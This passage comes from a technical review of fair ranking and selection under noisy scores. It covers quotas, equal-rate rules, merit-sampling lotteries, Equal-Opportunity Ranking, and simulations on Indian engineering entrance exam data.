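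Two other papers measure how fragile a ranking is. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, vary the weights. One of their measures is the probability that the same k candidates stay on top when the weights are drawn at random from an acceptable range. If any weight on grades between 50 and 70 percent is equally acceptable, Cleo gets in for about 64 percent of them. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, keep the formula fixed and change one candidate's data, which is closer to the problem of noise. In their made-up ranking of computer science departments, the top department would fall to third if it had four fewer papers in one field, but it would take 17 fewer to drop it to fourth. Exact calculation is intractable in general, so they estimate stability by sampling. They call a cluster of near-equal candidates a dense region. If the cutoff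 falls inside a dense region with members of both groups, a group count that depends only on the weights is close to chance.

### Quotas on a shortlist

Many employers use a score to choose whom to interview, then hire based on the interviews. A quota on the shortlist guarantees interviews, but the final shares of hires can still be unequal. Emelianov and colleagues (2020) modelled this two-stage process by assuming that the second stage reveals true quality exactly and that the selector then takes the best people on the shortlist.

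In the running example, the groups are equally qualified, but the noise is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The selector interviews 400 people for the 200 places.

| Rule for the shortlist | Interviewed, A and B | Selected, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind ranking | 228 and 172 | 93 and 107 |
| Equal-rate rule | 200 and 200 | 86 and 114 |

The equal-rate rule makes the final shares less equal. More of group A's members reached the shortlist through lucky scores, and the selector discovers this in the interviews. To end with 100 from each group, the selector would have to interview even more members of group A than under group-blind ranking. Emelianov and colleagues found the same reversal in an example with a larger difference in noise, and left a full analysis for later work. But when the shortlist was only a little longer than the number of places, the equal-rate rule gave the most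 equal result.

They also proved that equal rates on the shortlist raise the average quality of the final selection if the shortlist is close enough in length to the number of places, or if it includes more than half of all candidates. Between these lengths, the rule can lower quality. In their numerical examples, the gains reached 40 percent and the losses never exceeded 2 percent. In the example here, average true quality is about 1.68 with either shortlist, so the choice changes little except the group shares.

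The assumption of perfect interviews is optimistic. If interviewers also judge group A less accurately, their errors will change the final shares again. A selector who needs to hire a certain number of people from a group has to apply the quota at the last stage.

### Equal rates and unequal quality

Equal selection rates do not mean that the people selected are equally qualified. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, proved that when a selector takes a fixed fraction of a group, the share of selected people who exceed any given standard of true quality is at least as high with less noise. The proof does not assume normal distributions, but it does require that the noisier scores contain the same kind of error on a larger scale. Comparing two groups also requires that they have the same distribution of true quality.

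With normal distributions, the average true quality of those selected is

average = μ + η × √reliability × φ(z) / α

where α is the group's selection rate, z is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction α above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. At a rate of 10 percent, z is 1.28 and φ(z)/α is 1.755. Group A's reliability is 0.5, so its selected members average 0.707 × 1.755, or 1.24. For group B, with a reliability of 0.8, the figure is 0.894 × 1.755, or 1.57. On accurate scores both groups would average 1.755. About 47 of the 100 people selected from group A are truly among the top 10 percent of their group, compared with about 68 of the 100 from group B.

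An employer who adopts the equal-rate rule may therefore find that hires from group A perform worse, even though the groups in this example are equally able and the whole gap comes from the test. The employer may wrongly conclude that group A is less able or that the quota lowered standards. Lu and Smits make the general point that one cannot tell from such a gap alone whether the cause is noise, different cutoffs or a real difference.

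A fixed pass mark behaves differently, because noise then changes how many people get in. For example, if 85 percent of candidates truly meet the standard, those who pass on accurate scores average 0.274. Noise of 0.72 lowers the pass rate to 80 percent and raises the average to 0.284. The selection is worse, since the noise rejects some good candidates and admits some bad ones, but the average improves because the group is smaller. Lu and Smits show that, with normal distributions and errors unrelated to true quality, this can happen only if more than about 80 percent would pass on accurate scores. Average quality is a safe measure for comparing rules only when the number of places is the same, as it is here:

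| Rule | Places, A and B | Average true quality, A | Average true quality, B | Average, everyone selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind ranking | 126 and 74 | 1.16 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Group-blind with four-fifths rule | 111 and 89 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.39 |
| Equal-rate rule | 100 and 100 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| Expected-quality ranking | 74 and 126 | 1.34 | 1.47 | 1.42 |

The equal-rate rule selects better candidates than group-blind ranking does, and the four-fifths rule falls in between. Emelianov and colleagues proved this more generally. If both groups have the same normal distribution of true quality, and the scores are unbiased but noisier for one group, the equal-rate rule gives higher average quality than group-blind ranking at every selection rate except one half, where the two rules select the same people. A γ-rule with γ below 1 gives lower average quality than the equal-rate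 rule, but never lower than group-blind ranking.

This is because group-blind ranking selects people from both groups down to the same score, 1.62, which implies an expected true quality of 0.81 in group A but 1.30 in group B. Replacing the last person selected from group A with someone from group B just below the cutoff gains almost half a point of expected quality. Each further swap gains less. At equal selection rates, the last people selected have expected qualities of 0.91 in group A and 1.15 in group B, so swaps still help. They stop helping at 74 people from group A and 126 from group B, where both expected qualities are 1.02.

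No quota can beat expected-quality ranking on this measure. A selection's expected total quality is the sum of its members' estimates, so choosing the k highest estimates maximizes it. But this argument assumes that the selector has the right estimates. A selector who wrongly believes that group A's scores are as reliable as group B's will produce the group-blind list, with an average of 1.36, and would do better with equal rates. The best quality-based argument for the equal-rate rule seems to be that it doesn't require knowing how noisy the scores are.

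The equal-rate rule lowers average quality by only about 1 percent here compared with expected-quality ranking, but the loss grows with the difference in noise between the groups. If group A's scores were pure noise and group B's were exact, expected-quality ranking would give all 200 places to group B, for an average quality of 1.40. The equal-rate rule would fill half the places at random, and average quality would be 0.88.

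The rule raises quality over group-blind ranking if it moves the group shares toward the expected-quality split, and lowers it if it moves them away. It can move them away when unequal noise and bias partly cancel. For example, with a bias of 0.5 against the noisier group A, group-blind ranking gives group A 92 places. The best number is still 74, so raising group A's places to 100 lowers quality, though only by about 0.01. If group A's scores are more spread out because its true quality varies more, group A should have more than half the places, so the rule also lowers quality.

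A difference in average scores is the hardest case to judge, because the scores look the same whether the gap comes from bias or from a real difference in quality. Suppose the noise is 1 in both groups and group A scores 0.5 lower on average, so that group-blind ranking gives it 70 places. If the gap is entirely bias, the equal-rate rule restores the best split and raises average true quality from 1.22 to 1.24. If the gap is real, so that true quality averages −0.5 in group A and 0 in group B, the best split gives group A only 43 places, and the rule lowers average quality from 1.05 to 0.99. The possible loss is about three times the possible gain, so a selector who cared only about average quality and considered only these two explanations would need to be at least 75 percent sure that the gap was bias before adopting the rule.

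## Theory: fairness rules that take uncertainty about merit into account

A quota guarantees nothing to an individual candidate, however well qualified. Several computer scientists have tried to define a merit-based guarantee for individuals that a selector can meet with imperfect scores.

The newer fairness rules start from the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each true quality a candidate might have, given their score. In the running example with equally qualified groups, a score of 2 in group A gives a bell curve centred on 1.0 with a spread of 0.71. For a group B candidate whose curve has the same centre, the spread is only 0.45, because that group's scores are less noisy. Expected-quality ranking uses only the centre of the curve, while the newer rules also use its spread.

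### A lottery weighted by the chance of belonging

Singh and colleagues propose ranking candidates by lottery. They call a lottery φ-fair if, for every candidate and every k,

chance of a top-k place ≥ φ × probability of truly belonging in the top k

The selector or a policymaker sets φ between 0, which imposes no constraint, and 1, which makes the lottery fully fair. The group A candidate with a score of 2 has a 35 percent probability of truly being among the best 200, but always just misses a place under expected-quality ranking. A fully fair lottery gives this candidate a 35 percent chance of selection, and a lottery with φ at 0.5 gives at least 17 percent.

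A selector can run a fully fair lottery by drawing one value at random from each candidate's posterior and sorting the candidates by these values. Each candidate then reaches the top k with exactly the posterior probability that they belong there. Statisticians call this technique Thompson sampling, and it is called "merit sampling" here. No other fully fair lottery is better for the selector, because full fairness makes each candidate's probability of belonging in the top k their minimum chance of a place. These minimums add up to k, as must the chances themselves, so no candidate can get more than the minimum unless another gets less.

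If the selector knows how noisy the scores are, merit sampling gives each group, on average, the number of places it would get with accurate scores. This is because the values drawn for a group have the same distribution as the group's true quality. In the running example, each group gets 100 places, compared with 126 and 74 under group-blind ranking. When group A's true quality is 0.5 lower on average, group A gets 58 places and the other group gets 142, however noisy the scores are.

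The lottery costs the selector quality, and it also costs the best candidates their places:

| Rule | Places, A and B | Average true quality | Chance at true quality 2, A and B | Chance at true quality 1, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-quality ranking | 74 and 126 | 1.42 | 48% and 93% | 15% and 29% |
| Equal-rate rule | 100 and 100 | 1.41 | 57% and 87% | 21% and 19% |
| Merit sampling | 100 and 100 | 1.14 | 37% and 70% | 18% and 21% |

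Merit sampling and the equal-rate rule give the same group shares here, but merit sampling selects much weaker candidates because it adds a random draw to scores that are already noisy. In both groups, a candidate with a true quality of 2 is more likely to be selected under the equal-rate rule. Merit sampling's guarantee is based on what the selector can infer from a score, so it protects people with middling scores who might be excellent. Some of their places would otherwise go to excellent people who scored well.

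### Buying less fairness for less cost

A selector who accepts a φ below 1 can run merit sampling with probability φ and otherwise rank by expected quality. That is φ-fair, but it usually wastes quality. Singh and colleagues show that a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of limits, does better. It chooses the probability p(x, j) that candidate x gets position j so as to maximise

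the sum over all x and j of p(x, j) × w(j) × expected quality of x

where w(j) is the value of position j to the selector. The limits are the φ-fairness condition for every candidate and every k, and the requirement that each candidate gets exactly one position and each position exactly one candidate. A second step turns the table of probabilities into a lottery over complete rankings. The method is fast enough for several hundred candidates.

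In one of their examples, three applicants compete for two equally valuable places. One is certain to do well, and each of the others has an even chance of doing so. If ties are broken at random, the first has a 92 percent probability of belonging in the top two, and the others have 54 percent each. With φ at 0.9, the simple mixture leaves out the certain applicant 7.5 percent of the time. The linear program instead always selects that applicant and gives each of the other two a 50 percent chance at the second place. That is 0.92 times their 54 percent probability of belonging in the top two, so the selector loses no expected value for any φ up to 0.92.

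The program needs each candidate's probability of belonging, which the selector usually has to estimate by simulation. With 100 candidates, about 5 million simulated draws will almost certainly bring every estimate within 0.001 of the true probability. After a correction, the guaranteed φ falls by at most 9 percent.

φ-fairness depends only on who is better than whom, and never on by how much. A researcher with a 1 percent chance of a huge breakthrough can get a single grant at most 1 percent of the time under a fully fair lottery, even if the expected benefit is larger than anyone else's. Singh and colleagues reply that a funder who wants such gambles should define merit differently, for instance as the probability of a breakthrough. This seems right, though it means that the definition of merit does a great deal of the work.

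### Equal fractions of the qualified

Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, study selectors who use a ranking only to decide which applications to read carefully, as with a shortlist. In their example, 12,000 applicants compete for 500 college places, and a model estimates the probability that a reviewer would find each applicant qualified. The model has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants and assigns 0.9 to 1,000 of them and 0.01 to the rest. It has much less information about the 2,000 minority applicants and assigns 0.1 to all of them.

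These probabilities are calibrated within each group, so about 10 percent of the members of a group who get a probability of 0.1 are qualified, and likewise for every other value. The model therefore implies that 990 majority and 200 minority applicants are qualified. But if the staff read applications from highest to lowest probability, they fill all 500 places after about 556 applications, all from the majority.

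Equal-Opportunity Ranking, the remedy Rastogi and Joachims propose, requires that at every k the top k contain the same fraction of each group's expected number of qualified candidates:

expected qualified from A in the top k / expected qualified in A = expected qualified from B in the top k / expected qualified in B

A random order would satisfy this on average, and Rastogi and Joachims use such a lottery as their standard of fairness. Their ranking aims to match it with far less reading. Here are the average results if the staff read until they have found 500 qualified applicants, and always judge correctly:

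| Order of reading | Applications read | Admitted from the majority | Admitted from the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 556 | 500 | 0 |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 489 | 11 |
| Merit sampling | 716 | 488 | 12 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,302 | 416 | 84 |
| Random | 5,042 | 416 | 84 |

Reading applications in proportion to group size barely helps, because nine in ten of the majority applications that the staff read are from qualified people, compared with one in ten of the minority applications they read. Merit sampling fails for the same reason. With Equal-Opportunity Ranking, the staff admit 42 percent of the qualified applicants in each group, but they have to read more than twice as many applications as they would if they read in order of probability.

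The rule makes sense only if someone checks the candidates afterwards. If the college admitted the first 500 people on the list without reading their applications, 323 would be from the minority, and about 192 of the 500 would be qualified, compared with 450 under the ordinary ranking.

### How the algorithm builds the list

In the paper's second example, the organisers of a medical trial look for four eligible people among 17 candidates in group A, who have had many diagnostic tests, and eight in group B, who have had few. The expected number of eligible people is four in each group. The highest probabilities of eligibility in group A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while the two highest in group B are both 0.6.

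The algorithm sorts each group by probability. At each position, it compares the best remaining candidate from each group and takes the one who leaves the smaller gap between the groups' fractions. For the first position, A's candidate would add 0.9/4, or 0.225, to A's fraction, and B's candidate would add 0.15 to B's, so B's candidate goes first. The second position goes to A, which puts A ahead by 0.075. The third goes to B, which puts B ahead by 0.075, and the fourth goes to A.

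| Rule | Selected, A and B | Expected eligible, A and B | Gap between fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 4 and 0 | 3.3 and 0 | 0.83 |
| In proportion to group size | 3 and 1 | 2.6 and 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 2 and 2 | 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.15 |

Proportional representation fails the test because it selects three people from group A and one from the smaller group B, although both groups have the same number of eligible people. The four-fifths rule and FA\*IR, with group B as the protected group, give the same split. Equal-Opportunity Ranking yields 3.0 eligible people on average instead of 3.3, so the organisers would have to examine more candidates to find four.

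The gap cannot be exactly zero at every position, because people come in whole numbers. Rastogi and Joachims prove that it never exceeds

½ × (p_A / N_A + p_B / N_B)

where p is the highest probability in each group and N is the group's expected number of qualified candidates. That is 0.19 in the trial, and less than 0.001 in the college example. They also bound the cost. The share of all qualified candidates that the list misses is above the lowest possible, for a gap of the same size, by at most

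gap × 2 / (N_A + N_B) × |p_A − p_B| / (p_A / N_A + p_B / N_B)

with p now standing for the probability of the last person selected from each group. For the four places this comes to 0.03, or about a quarter of one eligible person. When the gap is zero, no other selection that satisfies the rule finds more. The algorithm also works for more than two groups, using the gap between the highest and lowest fractions.

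The rule never changes the order within a group. In the college example, all 2,000 minority applicants have the same probability, so the rule does not specify which 840 of their applications the staff read.

### Rankings that do not jump

Candidates with close scores can swap places after a tiny change in a model's predictions, and training the same model again with a different random seed is enough to cause one. Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*, study models that sort candidates into classes, such as irrelevant, suitable and extremely relevant, and give a probability for each class. They call a ranking method γ-stable if

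largest change in any candidate's chance of any position ≤ γ × total change in all predicted probabilities

A method without randomness provably cannot be stable unless it ignores the predictions. As the predictions move gradually from one set to another, such a method has to switch rankings at some point, where an arbitrarily small change moves someone by at least a full position. For example, if two candidates have a 51 and a 49 percent chance of being suitable, sorting always puts the first one on top, and if the percentages swap, the order reverses. Merit sampling is stable with γ equal to 1. In the same example, the swap only lowers the first candidate's chance of the top position from 51 to 49 percent.

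The right side sums the changes for all candidates, so the guarantee is weaker for long lists. If each of 100 candidates' chances of being suitable moved by one percentage point, the total would be 2, and the bound would allow any change.

Stability also matters for groups. Suppose applicants from two groups are equally likely to be suitable, but a model estimates that likelihood at 50.1 percent for one group and 49.9 percent for the other. Sorting by these estimates puts every applicant from the first group ahead of every applicant from the second. Devic and colleagues use a similar case to show that sorting can turn an almost perfectly fair predictor into a very unfair ranking. Merit sampling keeps the difference between the groups about as small as it was in the predictions.

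Their main theorem makes this precise for many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as women and people aged 45 to 65. It assumes that the predictor is multiaccurate, meaning that for each group on a chosen list and each class, the average error in the predicted probability, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is at most α. Merit sampling then gives each group nearly the same chance of each position as it would with the true probabilities. The difference, again multiplied by the group's share, is at most L × n × α, where L is the number of classes and n is the number of candidates. A stricter condition, multicalibration, also requires accuracy within each band of predicted probabilities and extends the result to those bands.

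The theorem gives a weak guarantee unless α is very small. With three classes and 100 candidates, the bound is 300 × α. An average candidate has a 1 percent chance of any particular position, so the bound rules nothing out unless α is below about 1 in 30,000. Actual rankings could be much closer to fair than this worst case. Because each group's error is multiplied by its share of the population, the theorem also allows large errors in small groups. An α of 0.01 allows an average error of 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 5 percent of the population.

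A selector can mix merit sampling with the most useful ranking here too, and gets a proportional mixture of stability and usefulness.

### When the stated probabilities are wrong

Singh and colleagues accept that all of these guarantees depend on how accurate the selector's probabilities are. They argue that assumptions about merit belong in the posterior, where people can examine and dispute them. For example, an admissions officer who thinks tutoring inflates rich applicants' test scores should say what those scores imply about ability instead of subtracting an arbitrary number of points.

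That makes errors easier to find, but they can still do harm. Suppose the groups in the running example are equally qualified, but the test scores group A 0.5 too low and the selector takes the gap as real. Merit sampling then gives group A 58 places instead of 100, even though the lottery fully meets its own definition of fairness. The selector can also be wrong about noise. If it believes that group A's scores are as reliable as group B's, and attributes the wider spread of group A's scores to true quality, group A gets 126 places.

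Equal-Opportunity Ranking is more robust to bias that multiplies all of a group's probabilities by the same factor, because the rule compares fractions and the factor cancels out. If 20 percent of the minority applicants in the college example were qualified, instead of the stated 10, the order of reading would still give each group's qualified members the same chance of admission.

An overconfident model can lead to unequal selection even when its predictions are right on average for each group. Suppose the true probabilities in the majority are 0.6 for the 1,000 strong applicants and 0.043 for the rest, instead of the predicted 0.9 and 0.01. The expected number of qualified majority applicants is still 990, so a selector who checked only the group averages would not notice that the model is no longer calibrated. The staff would now read about 1,800 applications and admit 384 majority and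 116 minority applicants, or 39 percent of the qualified people in the majority and 58 percent of those in the minority.

A selector needs outcomes to check calibration, but it has few for groups it has rarely selected. Rastogi and Joachims point out that their ranking sends more candidates from the uncertain group to human reviewers, which improves the data for the next model. But they assume that the reviewers are always right. If reviewers underrate minority applicants, a model trained on their decisions can be perfectly calibrated to those decisions and still be wrong about merit.

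### The dispute over lotteries

Many people think it is reasonable for a shopping site to shuffle similar products but not for an employer to shuffle applicants. Singh and colleagues give several reasons. The site shuffles thousands of times, so equally good products get about equal attention. A job applicant takes part only once, so one of two equally good applicants gets the job and the other gets nothing, even though their chances were equal. Employers also have more to lose from a bad draw, and an outsider can hardly verify that a single decision was really random.

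They reply that the usual alternative is also close to random. An employer who prefers an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 to one with 3.90 is breaking a tie almost arbitrarily, though by a rule that is easy to defend. A lottery at least gives both applicants a chance. Devic and colleagues add the formal point that no method without randomness can treat candidates with identical predictions identically, because one of them has to come first. They also note that American professional basketball already uses a weighted lottery to decide which teams pick new players first, with last season's results as an imperfect measure of need.

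The reply is convincing for near-ties but much weaker when merit sampling picks someone with an even chance of doing well over someone who is certain to. The linear program is a reasonable compromise, since it can concentrate the randomness where it reduces utility only slightly. Rastogi and Joachims acknowledge that philosophers dispute the use of lotteries, but their own ranking needs one only to break ties, and its guarantee holds for the single list the selector uses.

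### Conflicts with fixed group shares

Singh and colleagues describe a job portal that has to recommend one person. Its data identify the best majority candidate and show that one of n minority candidates is slightly better, but not which one. A fully fair lottery gives each minority candidate a 1/n chance and never recommends anyone from the majority, because the best candidate is certainly someone else. Guaranteeing the majority a minimum share would therefore violate this standard of fairness. With 100 minority candidates, the lottery picks the best person only 1 percent of the time, so the portal has a strong reason to learn more about them. A portal that maximised expected quality would recommend the known majority candidate and lose almost nothing by not learning more.

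A lottery can also meet a quota if φ is low enough. When group A's true quality is 0.5 lower on average, a fully fair lottery gives group B an average of 142 of the 200 places. The equal-rate rule gives group B 100, so a lottery can satisfy that rule only if φ is at most about 0.70. Even a lottery that meets the quota on average can miss it in a single draw. In the example where each group gets 100 places on average, a split of 93 and 107 would be ordinary.

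Equal-Opportunity Ranking can violate a quota at one stage of a selection and satisfy it at another. In the college example, the staff read 42 percent of minority applications and only 4.6 percent of majority ones, but both groups had an admission rate of about 4.2 percent because about a tenth of each group was qualified. If a fifth of one group and a tenth of the other were qualified, the first group's admission rate would be twice the second's, so admissions would fail the four-fifths rule too.

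Some methods combine individual and group guarantees. Devic and colleagues cite work by Gorantla and others (2023) on lotteries that give individuals fair chances while every ranking drawn meets proportional group limits. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (Heuss, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses uncertainty to move documents free of gender stereotypes, the protected group, higher in search results. The method raises each protected document's score by a chosen multiple of its uncertainty and lowers the others' scores in the same way, without changing the order within either group. If it were applied to people with an uncertainty of 3 points each and a multiple of one half, a protected candidate would move from 76 to 77.5 and a rival from 78 to 76.5, so they would swap places. A gap of more than 3 points would leave their order unchanged, so the method limits how far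 merit estimates can be overridden but doesn't guarantee any group a fixed number of places.

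## Simulations and experiments with real data

Because nobody can observe true quality, most experimenters who test ranking rules on real data treat a recorded score as true quality and add their own errors to it. These experiments can test whether the formulas still hold when distributions are skewed and groups differ in awkward ways, but they can't show how large the errors in real scores are or which group they affect, because the experimenter chose the added errors.

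### Noise added to exam scores

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) used the marks of 384,977 candidates in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), a group of highly selective engineering schools. About a quarter of the candidates were women. The total mark served as true quality. It averaged 30.8 for men and 21.2 for women, and its spread was 51.8 for men and 39.3 for women. The researchers then simulated a noisy estimate of each mark. Men's noise had a spread of 10 marks, and women's noise was 1, 4, 7 or 10 times as large. These choices imply very different reliabilities:

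| Group | Noise | Spread of observed scores | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 53 | 0.96 |
| Women | 10 | 41 | 0.94 |
| Women | 40 | 56 | 0.49 |
| Women | 70 | 80 | 0.24 |
| Women | 100 | 107 | 0.13 |

The marks are far from normally distributed. In *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) used the same data to estimate that candidates needed about 170 marks for admission, which would put about 2.5 percent of them above that score. A normal curve with the men's average and spread would put fewer than 0.4 percent of men above it.

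When the noise in women's scores was large and the selector took only a few candidates, the equal-rate rule raised average true quality by up to about 20 percent compared with group-blind ranking. When the selector took most of the candidates, the gain was up to 5 percent. When noise was similar for men and women, the rule lowered quality by about 2 percent in small selections and made no difference in large ones. The loss arises because more men than women had very high marks, and if scores are accurate for everyone, the rule replaces some of those men with women who have lower marks.

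This fits the theory fairly well. When women's noise is 100, the formulas for normal distributions predict that equal rates help if the selector takes fewer than about 43 percent or more than about 60 percent of candidates, and can hurt in between. But the noisiest version has a reliability of only 0.13 for women, and few selectors would knowingly use such a poor test for a quarter of their applicants.

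The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. Raising an average from 150 to 180 marks is a gain of 20 percent when measured from zero. But the exam has negative marking, and measured from the lowest possible total, −105, the same increase is a gain of 12 percent. The direction of the effect is therefore more informative than its size.

The same caution applies to the tests with non-normal quality mentioned earlier. Equal rates raised quality by up to 60 percent and never lowered it by more than 0.1 percent. But the noisy group's scores were so unreliable that group-blind ranking gave places to its members almost at random, and nearly any limit on their number would have raised quality.

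### Minimum shares as a remedy for bias

Bias is a different problem because it can leave the order within each group intact. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2018) models a selector who multiplies the true quality of everyone in one group by the same factor below 1. A factor of 0.8 turns 90 into 72 and 50 into 40, so the best candidates in that group lose the most points. According to Emelianov and colleagues' summary, the Rooney rule then raises the expected total quality of the people selected if the bias is large enough. The threshold depends on the distribution of quality, the size of the pool and the number of places.

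Celis and colleagues extended this to whole rankings, with a minimum at every position, as in FA\*IR. They proved that some set of minimums always recovers the best possible ranking, whatever the bias. If the true ranking has three members of group A in its top ten, requiring three will bring in the right three, because the bias hasn't changed the order within group A. The selector doesn't know the true ranking, but if quality has the same distribution in both groups, group A's expected number in the top k is k times its share of the pool. A proportional minimum is then a good guess, and the selector doesn't need to know the size of the bias to set it.

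This example shows the effect of a wrong guess. Suppose each group has 500 candidates, true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both, and there are 100 places. Ranking by true quality would select everyone above 90, with an average of 95. If the selector halves group A's scores, nobody from group A gets in, and the average falls to 90. Reserving at least 50 places for group A brings it back to 95. A minimum of 25 or 75 places, which is off by 25, gives an average of 93.75 and so recovers three-quarters of the loss. The first few reserved places raise the average most because they replace the weakest people selected from group B with the best of group A.

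The minimum has to be set more accurately when the bias is milder. If the selector takes only 10 percent off group A's scores and no rule applies, the group still gets about 26 places instead of 50, and the average is 93.9. With this bias, a minimum of 25 changes nothing, and a minimum of 75 does slightly more harm than the bias itself.

Celis and colleagues fitted smooth curves to men's and women's exam marks and drew 1,000 candidates at a time from them, with women making up a half, a third or a quarter. They either left the women's marks unchanged or simulated bias by halving or quartering them. They then filled 100 ranked positions, with higher positions counting for more, and varied the minimum share of places for women from zero to half. They averaged the results for each setting over 5,000 draws. With the right minimum, the quality of the ranking was close to the best possible. When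 there was bias, any minimum up to women's share of the pool improved on group-blind ranking, and the improvement was largest when the minimum roughly matched that share. Without bias, a minimum did little harm unless it was very strict.

The results were similar for a very different measure of merit, the citation counts of about nine million researchers, whose genders the team inferred from first names. This makes the finding less likely to be specific to one exam. But the biases were enormous. When the selector halves women's marks, a woman needs 340 marks to equal a man with 170, and the highest mark in the data was 424. With biases that large, a wide range of minimums is bound to look good.

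### Extra seats for women at the IITs

One simulation by Celis and colleagues used a milder bias. In 2011, women made up about 23 percent of the candidates for the IITs but fewer than 10 percent of those admitted. In 2018 the IITs began creating extra seats reserved for women, to ensure that women filled at least 14 percent of the places in each course. Celis and colleagues argue that marks understate girls' potential, because many girls in India get less schooling or have to help at home, so a girl with the same mark as a boy would probably do better once admitted. If marks did measure potential accurately, any such scheme would lower the average potential of the students admitted.

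To represent this, they raised women's marks by about 7.6 percent, measured from the lowest possible total, which gave men and women the same average. A woman with 170 marks would then have a true quality of about 191. With 10,000 places, reserving a minimum share of between 11 and 19.4 percent for women raised the average true quality of those admitted, and a minimum of 15 percent raised it most.

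Proportional representation would have been about 25 percent, well above the range that helped. The adjustment equalises the averages, but women's marks remain less spread out than men's (about 42 compared with 52), so fewer women are at the very top. The proportional rule of thumb therefore fails here even though the scores are biased in the simulation. The result also depends heavily on the 7.6 percent adjustment, which the researchers chose to close the gap in averages rather than estimating it from how well women did after admission.

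The actual policy of adding seats lowered average quality at every minimum above 10 percent, and did worse than a minimum share that admitted the same number of students. As Celis and colleagues acknowledge, this is a weak criticism because the policy was designed to admit more women without admitting fewer men, not to maximise the average.

Minimum shares have another advantage over correcting the scores. An interviewer who is openly hostile to a group can give its members arbitrarily low marks, which no rescaling will reliably undo. A minimum share still puts the group's highest scorers on the list, although a hostile manager can then refuse to hire them.

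### Several institutions at once

A minimum share set across all colleges can still leave a group with only the less popular places. Suppose two colleges have 50 places each, everyone prefers the first, and a strong bias in the scores ranks everyone in group A below everyone in group B. An overall quota admits 50 people from each group. If they then choose colleges in order of score, group B takes every place at the first college. Reserving 25 places for each group at each college prevents this.

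*Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested the two kinds of quota on the 2009 exam data, using the 33 most sought-after combinations of course and institute. It compared groups by gender and by official birth category. It measured fairness as the fraction of the disadvantaged group that got its first choice, divided by the same fraction for everyone else. This ratio was at least 0.9 with quotas at each institution and at most 0.5 with an overall quota. When candidates mostly agreed on which courses were best, which the researchers think is likely at the IITs, the overall quota did no better on this measure than no quota.

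The data don't include candidates' preferences, so the researchers simulated those too. In another test with artificial data and a very strong bias, they gave the two groups different favourite institutions. The ratio was at least 0.75 with quotas at each institution and at most 0.7 with an overall quota.

Quotas at each institution turn the selection into a separate competition for each group, so errors in the scores can't affect how often one group gets its first choice compared with the other. The effect on quality is less certain, because it depends on keeping the right order within each group. Celis and colleagues also simulated a noisy bias factor and found that their method still compared well with the alternatives on both fairness and quality. But this kind of noise can change the order within a group, which quotas can't correct. For example, Cleo and Eve are both in group A, with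 true qualities of 76 and 50. If Cleo's interviewer multiplies her score by 0.6 and Eve's interviewer multiplies hers by 0.95, Cleo gets 45.6 and Eve gets 47.5, so Eve takes the place reserved for group A.

### Equal-Opportunity Ranking against quotas

The exam simulations compare rules mainly by the average quality of those selected. Rastogi and Joachims instead tested whether rankings include the same fraction of each group's qualified members, which is the aim of their Equal-Opportunity Ranking. Using US Census data and a wide range of synthetic data sets, they compared it with proportional quotas, minimum shares, merit sampling and a rule that equalises exposure.

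The other methods usually failed the test when a model was much less certain about one group. Equal-Opportunity Ranking passed it reliably and still placed qualified people high on the list. The medical trial from the previous section, with 17 people in group A, eight in group B and four places, gives an idea of the differences:

| Rule | Gap between the groups' fractions |
|---|---|
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 0.15 |
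| Merit sampling | 0.29 |
| Proportional quota | 0.50 |
| Equal exposure | 0.58 |
| By probability | 0.83 |

Equal exposure does badly in an unexpected way. Both groups have four eligible people on average, so the rule gives them the same total exposure over all 25 positions. Because group B has only eight members to share that exposure, the rule pushes them to the top, at the expense of the group with more certain predictions. When the groups are about the same size, the group with less certain predictions is disadvantaged instead.

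Equal-Opportunity Ranking predictably performed best, since it is designed to minimise the gap that the test measures. The other rules' failures are more informative because several of those rules are common remedies for unfair rankings.

Rastogi and Joachims also used their criterion to audit Amazon's shopping search. Such an audit is easier to adopt than a new ranking method because the company can run it without changing its rankings. Auditors still need trustworthy estimates of relevance, or they will mistake errors in the estimates for unfairness in the ranking.

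### Lotteries for films and conference papers

Singh and colleagues measured how much merit sampling reduces a ranking's usefulness to its users. They used a public dataset of 100,000 film ratings and defined a film's merit as its average rating across all users. They kept a random tenth of the ratings, so that many films had only a few, and estimated a range of plausible averages for each film. The task was to rank 40 films from one genre.

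Full merit sampling lowered ranking quality by less than one percentage point compared with sorting by expected rating. Even under the most extreme settings, the loss was at most 2 percent. Singh and colleagues say the industry would consider a loss of that size substantial but not catastrophic. The linear program from the previous section reduced the loss further.

However, the measure they used gives high scores even to poor rankings. It adds up the films' ratings, with more weight on higher positions, and divides by the best possible total. If the films' true averages centre on 3.3 stars with a spread of 0.5, a random order would still score about 94 percent. A loss of one or two points would then be a sizeable share of the roughly six points between a random order and the best one.

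The live trial took place at KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online that year. Participants could use a paper recommendation system, and Singh and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to either a ranking by estimated relevance or merit sampling. The system estimated relevance mainly from how much the words in a paper overlapped with those in the participant's own publications.

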